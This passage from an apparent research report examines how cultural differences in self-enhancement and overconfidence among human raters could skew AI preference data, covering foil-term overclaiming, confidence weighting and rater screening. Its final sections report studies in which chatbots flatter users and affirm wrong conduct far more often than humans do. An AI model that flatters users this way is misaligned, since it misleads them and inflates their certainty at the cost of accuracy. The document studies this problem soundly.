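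These groupings do not match the usual division between individualistic and collectivistic cultures. South Korea fits the expectation of East Asian modesty, but Macao, which is largely Chinese, does not, and Sweden is as restrained as South Korea. Fell and König (2018), in *Examining Cross-Cultural Differences in Academic Faking in 41 Nations*, compared the PISA answers with ratings of each country's culture. They found that students overclaimed more in countries with strong in-group collectivism, meaning pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if collectivism made people modest about what they know.

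Fell and König also found more overclaiming in cultures that put more weight on kindness to others and on equality between men and women, which is hard to explain simply. In earlier work with other colleagues, they had found more of it in countries with larger shadow economies, weaker democracy and less control of corruption. Perhaps students in some countries see less harm in an untrue answer on a form, which would reflect different norms about honesty and not necessarily a higher opinion of themselves. The data can't settle this, because they cover only 41 countries and many cultural traits vary together.

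Translation is a more basic problem for any comparison across languages. An invented term has no correct translation, and a literal one may sound plausible in Turkish but absurd in Finnish. Jerrim and his colleagues limited their study to English-speaking countries for this reason. The 64-country and 41-country comparisons were not limited in this way, so some of the differences they found between countries may come from how the invented terms were translated.

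All three studies also reuse answers from 2012, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The same countries may not rank highest today, and adults may not follow the same order as teenagers. There seem to be no comparable foil data covering adults across many countries. Jerrim and colleagues cite a small study by Butler and Nelson in which overclaiming fell during childhood but ten-year-olds still did more of it than adults. The level of overclaiming in PISA may therefore be a poor guide to the level among adult raters, even if the differences between countries persist.

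### Boasting, mistaken memory and careless answers

A student who says they understand "declarative fractions", a made-up term, has overstated their knowledge, but not necessarily to look good. They may have confused the term with a real one or ticked boxes without reading.

Confusion probably explains many of the answers about "proper number". Jerrim and colleagues found that students in the middle half of the scale often claimed to know that term but not the other two. Readers raised the same concern in comments on *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (2019), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman about the earlier version of the study. One had mixed up "proper number" with "perfect number", a real term. Another suggested that an immigrant reading in a second language might take it for the English name of something familiar, such as a prime number. That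 could explain part of the higher scores among immigrants, and raters in other countries could make the same mistake if given an English list of foils.

A commenter suggested two remedies, using nonsense words that resemble nothing real or using real terms so advanced that practically no respondent could know them. Nonsense words reduce innocent confusion but make the trick easier to spot. Advanced terms would work for teenagers but less well for a rater pool that includes people with doctorates.

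Overclaiming scores may also reflect careless answering. Across the 64 countries, 19.5% of students reported knowing every term on the list, which they could have done by ticking the same box all the way down. Jerrim and colleagues checked for this by comparing overclaiming with the effort that students said they had put into the test. The correlation was 0.01, and overclaimers reported no more truancy than others. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because students who tick the top box everywhere would report great effort, students who rush might report little, and these effects could cancel out.

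Better evidence comes from questions where the flattering answer is to disagree. Only 29% of the students who overclaimed most said they give up easily when a problem is hard, compared with 47% of those who overclaimed least. A habit of agreeing with everything would have produced the opposite. About two-thirds of the students who overclaimed most also believed they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of those who overclaimed least. Among students with the same test results, background and school, the difference in confidence about such practical calculations was still more than 0.4 standard deviations. Students who overclaim in PISA therefore also tend to overrate their own ability, at least in mathematics.

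Overclaiming's connection with personality is less clear. Paulhus and colleagues, who did much to develop the technique, found in 2003 that narcissists overclaimed more. Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, found no relation with the triad's three traits, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Goecke and colleagues, in a study of 897 German children that Jerrim and colleagues cite, found no strong evidence of a relation with honesty and humility, or with cognitive ability. They suggested studying overclaiming as a question of how well people judge their own knowledge. If they are right, a foil score would measure a rater's ability to notice gaps in their own knowledge more than their vanity.

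Expertise may also raise overclaiming scores. *Enhancing the comparability of self-reported knowledge using the overclaiming technique*, a 2018 conference paper from Charles University in Prague, describes a test of 374 Czech university students on computing terms, some of them invented. Computing students claimed almost twice as much familiarity with the invented terms as education students did. They may have exaggerated because they thought of themselves as experts, or had more real knowledge from which to guess a meaning, or both. An auditor who penalized raters for every invented term they claimed to know could therefore remove specialists.

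Correcting for overclaiming can still improve self-reports. Vonkova and colleagues found that the correlation across countries between how familiar students said they were with mathematics and how well they did on the PISA test rose from 0.13 to 0.66 after the correction. Some of that increase is expected because students who know more mathematics are better at recognising fake terms, which the correction rewards. Even so, the uncorrected claims were nearly useless for comparing countries. A recruitment form that asks raters in 20 countries to describe their expertise may have the same weakness.

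For rating work, the consequences of overclaiming may matter more than its cause. Jerrim and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and Rand suggesting that people who overclaim also judge fake news to be more accurate. Someone who thinks they recognise an invented term, whether from vanity or faulty memory, might also fail to notice one in an AI answer. Nobody has tested this with raters from different countries.

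### Three forms of overconfidence

Claiming to know a term is different from judging how well one has done at a task, and people can misjudge their performance in several ways. In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) argue that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three separate errors. Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs of answers for which the correct choice is known.

- **Overestimation** is thinking one's own score is higher than it is. The rater believes that 80 labels are correct, but only 65 are.
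- **Overplacement** is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. The rater expects to beat 70% of the other raters but beats 40%.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one is right. The rater is 90% certain of each of 50 labels, and 35 of them are correct.

Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own score but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their score but think they did better than others. Their explanation is that people know only roughly how they did, and know even less about how others did. Suppose a rater expects most people to score 60 on a test, but it is so hard that everyone scores 30. The rater notices the difficulty and guesses that they scored 40. Having seen nobody else's work, they guess that the others scored 50. Limited information can thus lead the rater to overestimate their own score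 by 10 points and place themselves below average, without any vanity or modesty.

Differences in task difficulty can distort comparisons between countries. If raters in Nairobi work on medical questions while raters in Toronto work on restaurant reviews, the Kenyans may seem underconfident about their rank and overconfident about their scores only because their task is harder. The same could happen if one group works in a second language. A fair comparison needs tasks that are about equally hard for both groups.

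In *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) measured all three errors in two studies. The first compared people in the United States and Britain with people in India and China. The second used a new task to compare Americans with Indians. In both, difficulty affected overestimation and overplacement across cultures as Moore and Healy described, which suggests that the tests worked similarly in each culture. Indian participants overestimated their scores more, but neither overplacement nor overprecision differed consistently between cultures.

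*Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (2018), a conference poster by the same three researchers from May of that year, reported no systematic cultural differences in overestimation or overplacement, but greater overprecision in collectivistic cultures. Moore and colleagues published the full article in October, so its account should take precedence. The main finding moved from one form of overconfidence to another between the poster and the article, which suggests that any cultural differences in their data were small or depended on the task.

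The Indian result does not support the assumption that people in collectivistic cultures are modest about their own performance. But it comes from two studies by one team, and participants in such research may differ from Indian raters in age, schooling or experience.

Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's judgments, increases with age, while overestimation and overplacement have little relation to age. They suggest that experience may make people more certain without making them better calibrated. A company whose raters are students in one country and retired professionals in another could therefore find a difference in certainty that comes from age rather than culture.

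### Betting on one's own rank

In *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018), Muthukrishna, Henrich, Heine, Hamamura and colleagues used coins to measure where people thought they ranked. They tested 319 university students: 66 European Canadians, 63 East Asian Canadians, 109 Hong Kong Chinese and 81 Japanese. The students took a mathematics test of 30 word problems and an empathy test in which they had to recognise emotions from 72 pictures of people's eyes.

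Before and after each test, students spread ten coins over ten boxes, each representing a tenth of the participants at their university. Someone who expected to do a little better than average might put four coins on the box for the 60th to 69th percentiles, two on each neighbouring box and one on each of the boxes beyond. The average position of the coins gives the student's expected rank, and overplacement is the expected rank minus the real one. The spread of the coins shows how certain the student is. Half of the experiment used real money, and students could keep what they had put in the correct box. The other half used worthless tokens.

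The table gives average overplacement in percentile points, so that a positive number means students ranked themselves too high.

| Condition | European Canadians | East Asian Canadians | Hong Kong Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the empathy test, unpaid | 10.5 | 11.1 | 6.3 | −2.5 |
| Before the empathy test, paid | 13.7 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| After the mathematics test, unpaid | −4.0 | −1.3 | 1.4 | −2.9 |
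| After the mathematics test, paid | −0.8 | −1.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 |

The first row resembles the results of older research. Canadians of both backgrounds ranked themselves too high before a vague task with nothing at stake, and the Japanese did not. With money at stake, all four groups ranked themselves too high. After the mathematics test, the paid Japanese students were the most overconfident of the four groups and the only group whose error was statistically significant.

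The details only weakly support the idea that money brings out a confidence that Japanese people otherwise hide. Payment was associated with a rise of 11.4 points in Japanese overplacement, but the students' own estimates of their rank rose by only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. The remaining 7.7 points arose because the paid Japanese students ranked lower on the tests than the unpaid ones. The statistical model also assumes that payment had the same effect on both tests, so the two paid rows are not separate evidence.

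The experiment gives stronger evidence that leaving out people's real performance can mislead. The common measure of overconfidence is how far people rank themselves above the 50th percentile. The Japanese were the least overconfident of the four groups by this measure after the paid empathy test. When Muthukrishna and colleagues subtracted people's real ranks instead, the Japanese were the most overconfident, though only by a very small margin. An auditor should therefore compare raters' estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy on items whose correct labels are known.

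The groups ranked differently again on certainty. East Asian Canadians were the most certain, putting their coins in the fewest boxes, followed by European Canadians, Japanese and Hong Kong Chinese. The Hong Kong students spread their coins more widely than the European Canadians by half a standard deviation, and more widely still when the money was real. Muthukrishna and colleagues had expected the reverse, because earlier research had found Chinese participants more overprecise than Westerners. But they acknowledge that they could not measure how certain each student should have been. A narrow spread shows overconfidence only if the coins land in the wrong boxes too often. All groups won about as much as they would have by chance, so nobody had much reason to be certain.

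### Different rankings from the same people

Measures of self-enhancement can conflict even for the same people, so differences between samples might not be the only reason one study finds the Japanese modest and another finds Indians overconfident. The students in the coin experiment also filled in two standard self-enhancement questionnaires. The Hong Kong Chinese scored 0.56 standard deviations below the European Canadians on a self-esteem scale, but 0.50 standard deviations above them when students compared themselves with others of their own sex on ten traits. Before the unpaid empathy test, the Hong Kong Chinese did not differ significantly from the European Canadians in overplacement, and they were less certain of their rank. Hong Kong could therefore appear more self-enhancing than Canada, less so, or about the same, depending on which result a researcher chose to publish.

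The Japanese results were more consistent. Japanese participants scored 1.21 standard deviations below the European Canadians on self-esteem and 0.64 below on the comparison with other students. Their higher overplacement when paid is the exception. Researchers have done much of their work on East Asian modesty in Japan, so they may overestimate how well the measures agree elsewhere.

Across all 319 students, the measures were at most weakly correlated. Self-esteem had a correlation of −0.01 with overplacement. The comparison with other students had a correlation of 0.20, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in overplacement. Neither questionnaire was related to certainty. A person's questionnaire score therefore barely predicts how far they will misjudge their rank on a test, and there is no reason to expect it to predict their labels any better.

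A single self-enhancement score for each country would average these measures as if they all measured the same thing. The score would depend mostly on which tests went into it, and using it to correct preference data could easily push the labels in the wrong direction. An auditor would do better to choose the measure closest to the suspected problem. For example, if raters in one country may be marking answers "much better" on too little evidence, the auditor could test how often they are right when they say they are sure, using the same kind of answers that they label.

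## Choosing and weighting raters by what they say about themselves

Raters on labelling projects answer questions about themselves before anyone can check their labels. They may have to say which subjects they know and how good their English is, and later how sure they are of each label or whether they can judge an answer at all. What they say influences who gets the work, which tasks each rater receives and how much each label counts. Self-enhancement could therefore alter a dataset even if it had no effect on how raters compare AI answers.

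### Claims at sign-up

Recruitment platforms generally test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-reports, but applicants' own claims often decide which tests they take. Outlier (2025), a platform of the data company Scale AI, tells applicants to choose at most ten skills. It checks their CVs against LinkedIn and other sites, tests the chosen skills in short video assessments, and shows people only the projects that match their verified skills. Outlier says it has more than 900,000 verified experts and reaches 52 countries.

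Other companies work in similar ways. Prolific's *Domain Experts* tells participants to keep their answers about languages, education and skills up to date if they want an invitation to become verified experts. Verification can mean a short skills test or a document check. According to Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, people can also qualify for AI work through verified experience alone. Prolific's *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand* describes a final assessment in which candidates rank model outputs and look for factual errors. DataAnnotation tests applicants in their own area of expertise. OpenAI's *Contribute to real-world knowledge work* begins with a form about background and expertise, and OpenAI's partners may check the qualifications afterwards.

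These procedures guard against overclaiming much better than against modesty. People who exaggerate a skill will face a test they can fail, but people who leave it off the form may never be tested. Suppose 100 heat-pump engineers apply in each of two countries, and all of them would pass. If 80 list the skill in one country and 50 in the other, the project ends up with 80 experts from the first and 50 from the second, and later tests can't close that gap. No platform seems to publish figures by country on who lists which skills, so the size of this effect is unknown.

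Less is public about how AI laboratories choose the people who compare answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what laboratories disclose, reports that Meta tested the people who wrote example answers for its Llama 2 model on grammar, reading comprehension and its own guidelines. Meta did not say whether the raters who supplied preference data took the same tests, and it disclosed nothing comparable for later models. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose its raters in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else. Neither company relied mainly on how raters described themselves, but both accounts describe practices from several years ago.

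Academic papers often leave the same gap. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers on language technology. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Someone auditing a published dataset therefore often can't tell from the paper how well the raters read the language they were judging.

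### How well the claims predict accuracy

Of the claims raters make about themselves, language level has the most evidence behind it. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Russian speakers' ratings of their own English correlated at 0.44 with their scores on a standard test, close to the 0.47 that an earlier meta-analysis had found for language skills in general. A correlation of this size is useful but weak. Assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, if a project accepted the half of applicants who rated themselves highest, about 65% of them would also be in the top half on the test, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

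Self-ratings predict language skill less well among people who are all proficient. *Dictation and vocabulary knowledge tests for adult native Chinese readers* found that native readers' overall ratings of their own Chinese correlated only weakly with their test scores. Research projects still often accept people's claims to be native speakers. For example, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recruited ten self-described native speakers per language to judge how confident AI answers sounded.

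The same rating can also mean different things in different groups. *When a seven is not a seven* (Tomoschuk, Ferreira and Gollan, 2019) compared self-ratings with picture-naming scores for 1,044 Spanish–English and 519 Chinese–English bilinguals. Chinese–English bilinguals scored higher than Spanish–English bilinguals with the same self-rating at the top of the scale, and lower at the bottom. Modesty alone can't explain this, because it would move every rating the same way. The two groups seem to have used the scale differently. Recruiting only people who rate themselves at the top of the scale would then set a different standard for each group.

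Raters' claims about their expertise and confidence are less reliable than their claims about language in the few studies that check them. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and board members and 174 junior researchers to sort short descriptions of management research into four quality levels. The raters also stated how confident they were and how well they knew the topic. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the work.

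Editors' confidence was barely related to whether they were right (Spearman $r = 0.056$, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. The juniors' correlation was 0.095, which is statistically reliable only because they gave 2,530 ratings. The editors' familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy either (correlation 0.013).

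The task was unusually hard. Individual editors were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was little accuracy for confidence to predict. A journal's standing is also a debatable measure of an idea's quality. But the models that Gong and colleagues trained on publication records were more confident when they were right, so some cases were recognisably easier. Confidence might predict accuracy better on questions of fact.

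In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025), fifty people who wanted a piece of software each received two plans for it, one from GPT-4 and one from a hired professional, and guessed which was which. More than half called themselves advanced or expert users of AI, but people who rated their expertise higher did not consistently guess better. The sample is small, and recognising an AI's writing is not the same as judging its quality.

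Some things people say about themselves do help predict their accuracy as raters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A week earlier, they had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or other demographics did, and sceptics caught more of the errors. The useful questions were about trust in AI, not the rater's own ability. Neither this study nor the two before it compared countries, so they can't show whether a claim of expertise is more informative in one country than in another.

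### What happens when confident raters count for more

Some projects ask raters how confident they are in each label. The raters in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a dataset about protests in Bangladesh, scored their confidence from 0 to 1. The average was 0.82, and the published data include the scores so that users can filter out uncertain labels. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) weighted its measure of agreement by confidence, so a rater who answered 5 on a five-point scale counted five times as much as one who answered 1. In a dataset from several countries, both methods would reduce the influence of any country whose raters habitually chose lower numbers.

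A common way to turn confidence into influence uses log-odds. Suppose every question has one right answer, and raters make their mistakes independently. A vote from someone who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$. Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so the project can give each vote a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

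and choose the answer with the larger total. This is the best rule available if $p$ is the rater's real accuracy. The trouble starts when $p$ is only what the rater says.

Take two groups of raters who are each right 70% of the time. People in the first group say they are 90% sure, and people in the second say 60%. Their weights are

$$w_1 = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20, \qquad w_2 = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

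Each vote from the first group counts about 5.4 times as much as a vote from the second, although the correct weight for both is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. With these weights, one confident rater who chose answer A would outvote five cautious raters who chose B, even though B would be right about 97% of the time.

The error also makes the whole panel less accurate. With three raters from each group, the three confident ones decide every question, because even a two-to-one majority among them outweighs the other three raters combined. The panel is then right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if all six raters had equal weight and a coin toss settled ties.

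*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked three AI models to mark student work and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's confidence stayed close to its own average, which was 60 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini. Stated confidence did not help to identify accurate marks, and GPT and Gemini were slightly more confident when their errors were larger. Log-odds weights based on the averages would have given Gemini almost five times the influence of Claude. The researchers instead weighted the models by their measured accuracy.

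Confidence is sometimes useful, though. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which reviews methods for combining labels, describes one study in which confidence information made the combined labels more accurate. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022), however, describes a mathematical model in which weighted voting made more errors than a simple majority. Both results can be right. A rater who reports 90% confidence on some questions and 60% on others may be showing which ones they find hard, and a project can use that. Comparing one person's 90% with another person's 60% is much riskier, because cultural habits in reporting confidence would affect the comparison.

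### Judging an answer or passing on it

Raters also say something about themselves when they choose whether to judge an item at all. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. The study accepted only people who reported good English, and it let them answer "I do not understand this message" for any comment.

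Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose that option for an average of 6% of comments. The figure was 4% in the Indian cultural sphere, 3% in Latin America and the Arab countries, and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the "Sinosphere", meaning China and culturally related countries. Each person rated 40 comments, so these averages amount to between two and three admissions per rater in North America and fewer than one in the Sinosphere. Men chose the option for 3% of comments and women for 5%.

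This pattern is the opposite of what language ability would predict, since many of the people who most often said they did not understand were reading their first language. It also doesn't fit a simple picture of East Asian modesty. People who had claimed good English to get the work may have been reluctant to admit difficulty. Alternatively, noticing that a comment makes no sense may require fluency, and English speakers who join an online panel in China may be unusually well educated. Individuals also varied more than regions did. The study had no comprehension test that could separate these explanations.

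Davani and colleagues removed the "I do not understand" answers before analysing the ratings, as many projects would. This drops the answers of people who admitted they didn't understand, but keeps the guesses of those who wouldn't admit it. Asking raters to skip unfamiliar material therefore removes guesses only from raters who are willing to skip it, and that willingness may differ by country.

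### Which group gains depends on the question

In the coin experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the groups ranked differently depending on the measure. If raters behaved the same way, asking "How good are you?" would favour European Canadians over people from Hong Kong, asking "How good are you compared with others?" would do the opposite, and asking "How sure are you?" would give the most weight to East Asian Canadians.

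A project could favour and penalise the same people. It might recruit many raters in Hong Kong because they rank themselves above their peers, then discount their labels because they report low confidence. Asking raters "How many of these did you get right?" might rank the groups differently again, since Indian participants overestimated their scores more than Americans did in the studies by Moore and colleagues.

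All of this is inference, because the participants were not rating AI answers and nobody appears to have asked raters in several countries these questions and then checked their labels. Until someone does, a project team has to examine each question it asks and how it uses the replies.

### Tests, known answers and their costs

The most direct remedy is to test every applicant, including those who do not claim the skill. The crowd raters in *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, took a ten-question test in their subject, and 24 of the 33 passed. One of the three physics undergraduates recruited for a more specialised role failed a similar test, despite having a suitable background. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers recruited 15 people per language who claimed an advanced level and kept the six who did best on a trial of the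 task.

Testing everyone takes time and money, and short tests misclassify some raters. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. Longer tests reduce both errors but drive applicants away.

Projects continue the check during the work with known-answer questions, which raters cannot tell from ordinary tasks but whose answers the project already has. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a project that made 5–10% of its questions hidden checks and rejected work that failed them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a stricter system for the Community Alignment dataset. Raters were organised into groups of 500 from a single country, and 9.4% of the training tasks were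 attention tests. No group could start the main work until its members had passed at least 85% of the tests.

If one question in ten is a check, a tenth of the paid work produces no new data. Strict rules also remove good raters. Davani and colleagues placed five control questions among the 40 comments and excluded anyone who missed one. Under that rule, a careful person who slips on 2% of questions would have about a 10% chance of being excluded. Attention tests also don't catch people who read carefully but know too little.

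Foils can show whether people in one country inflate their claims of knowledge on sign-up forms more than people in another. But rejecting individuals based on a short list of foils would be unreliable and could remove specialists.

An "I cannot judge this" option helps only if raters lose nothing by using it. They need the same pay whether they judge or pass, and passing must not hurt their record, because platforms often make future work depend on past approval. But Beck and colleagues found that participants corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort, and effort may also affect whether raters judge or pass. Raters who want to finish quickly may pass too often if passing is quicker than judging. If passing requires a written explanation, they may guess instead. The project can make the two take about equally long and send the skipped items to someone else.

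Weights based on measured accuracy don't reward raters for sounding sure, but they require many questions with known answers. Two raters who are both right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score 12 and 16 on a test of 20 questions. Log-odds weights would give the second rater 3.4 times the influence of the first through luck alone. Equal weights are safer until the project has more data on each person, although this kind of luck tends to average out across thousands of raters.

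### When the test itself favours a culture

A test can replace one cultural bias with another. An engineer in Osaka may be good at judging Japanese answers about heat pumps, yet fail a screening test in English. Question writers may also assume that raters know the units, brands or building standards of the writers' own country. The project would then record a difference in language or background as a lack of expertise, and the result would look more objective than a self-rating.

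The problem is worse when the "known" answer is somebody's opinion. *SongBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated songs, began with 29 candidates who had professional music backgrounds and kept the ten whose ratings best matched those of four elite experts and best separated good models from bad ones. This may produce a skilled panel, but it also selects people who share the four experts' taste. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* similarly selected raters by comparing their judgments of how certain phrases sounded in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin with the researchers' own coding. If Japanese readers heard a phrase differently from the researchers, the most typical of them could have been rejected.

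In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They point out that raters can agree with one another and still all misunderstand what they are supposed to measure. So the majority answer in one country is a poor standard for judging raters in another, even when raters in the first country agree strongly.

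Projects can limit the damage by testing raters in the language they will work in, and by having specialists from each country write and check the questions. They can also restrict answer keys to matters of fact, such as whether a heat pump delivers less heat as the air outside gets colder, and leave out questions whose answer may depend on the reader, such as which of two explanations is better. But a rater's score on factual questions shows little about their judgment of tone, tact or helpfulness, and a project may have no accuracy measure for weighting raters on those qualities.

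## Whether raters reward flattering answers, and whether culture changes this

A rater's opinion of themselves may also affect a label when the AI answer comments on them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have always been good with numbers and have worked out which heat pump their house needs, but their calculation is wrong. Answer A praises the user's reasoning and confirms the result, while Answer B points out that the calculation omits heat lost through the roof. Users who think well of their own arithmetic may prefer A, and a model trained on such choices could become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

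In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) attribute the appeal of flattery to the self-enhancement motive. They argue that people readily accept praise that fits a favourable view of themselves, and often like those who give it. They cite experiments in which compliments from a computer pleased even people who knew the compliments were insincere. There is good evidence that many people prefer flattering answers, but much less evidence that self-enhancement explains the preference or that the preference varies between countries.

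### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with humans on general requests for advice and on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which Stanford University (2026) describes as an average over the two sets. This must mean percentage points, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate there was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts. On the general requests, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%.

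The size of the gap depends on which humans supplied the comparison. For the general requests, the human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in a preprint with the same title that these answers probably reflect American norms. An answer that is too agreeable for Reddit might be ordinary politeness elsewhere. The 11 models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced.

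Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how people respond to such answers. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a conflict. Each read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of affirmation in points on a seven-point scale.

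| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
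| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Affirmation improved people's view of the answer and, to a greater extent, their view of their own conduct. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters to choose the more objective answer may not remove the bias. None of the traits Cheng and colleagues tested, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the size of the preference for flattering answers. They warn that the results may not hold in cultures with different social norms.

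Each participant in the experiments saw only one adviser, whereas raters usually compare answers side by side. The experiments also differ from most rating work in that the alternative to flattery was disapproval, so the results could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Five hundred people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking raters which answer is more useful might therefore produce less sycophantic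 labels than asking which one they prefer.

### Flattery and the better-than-average effect

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, connects flattery with self-enhancement more directly. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots, most of them about political issues. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned those views, or one with no special instructions, while a control group discussed cats and dogs.

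The flattering chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred these chatbots and saw them as unbiased, while seeing the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated validation from the facts the chatbots presented. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

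These experiments show that flattery can increase self-enhancement. They do not show that people who already self-enhance like flattery more, which would have to be true for cultural differences in self-enhancement to produce differences in ratings. People who doubt their abilities might even value reassurance more than people who take praise for granted. The result may also complicate audits, because raters who spend weeks reading flattering answers to their own messages might come to think more highly of themselves. A measurement of self-enhancement taken late in a project could then partly reflect the effect of the work.

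### What raters chose in three datasets

Raters' recorded choices show a much weaker preference for agreement than the experiments do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of preference data. In Chatbot Arena, a public platform, users vote between answers that usually come from different models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four answers. The researchers kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim, and had an AI judge place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

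| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |
| Community Alignment, English only | 16.5% | 67.8% | 15.7% |

Ties are the most common result in every row. With ties excluded, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment.

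Agreement is not always sycophantic, because the user may be right. The judge therefore also assessed whether each answer agreed with the user when it should have corrected them. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer did this in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. The figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. Some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is thus a preference for correct answers.

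However, the analysis may understate the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three AI judges assess which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were tied, in the same pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Any two judges gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time. Random errors in these verdicts would hide part of a real preference. Preferred answers were still slightly more agreeable in every dataset according to all three judges.

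### How both findings can hold

The experiments compared answers that differed sharply in how agreeable they were, while most pairs in the datasets differ little in this respect. Even a strong preference for hearing "you were right" over "you were wrong" will affect few labels if few pairs offer that choice. The experiments also dealt with personal conflicts in which the participant was probably at fault, whereas most conversations in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF involve factual claims.

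The findings differ less when the conversations are similar. When a Chatbot Arena user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the raters' role explain some of these differences. Raters may also care less about a compliment when someone else wrote the message.

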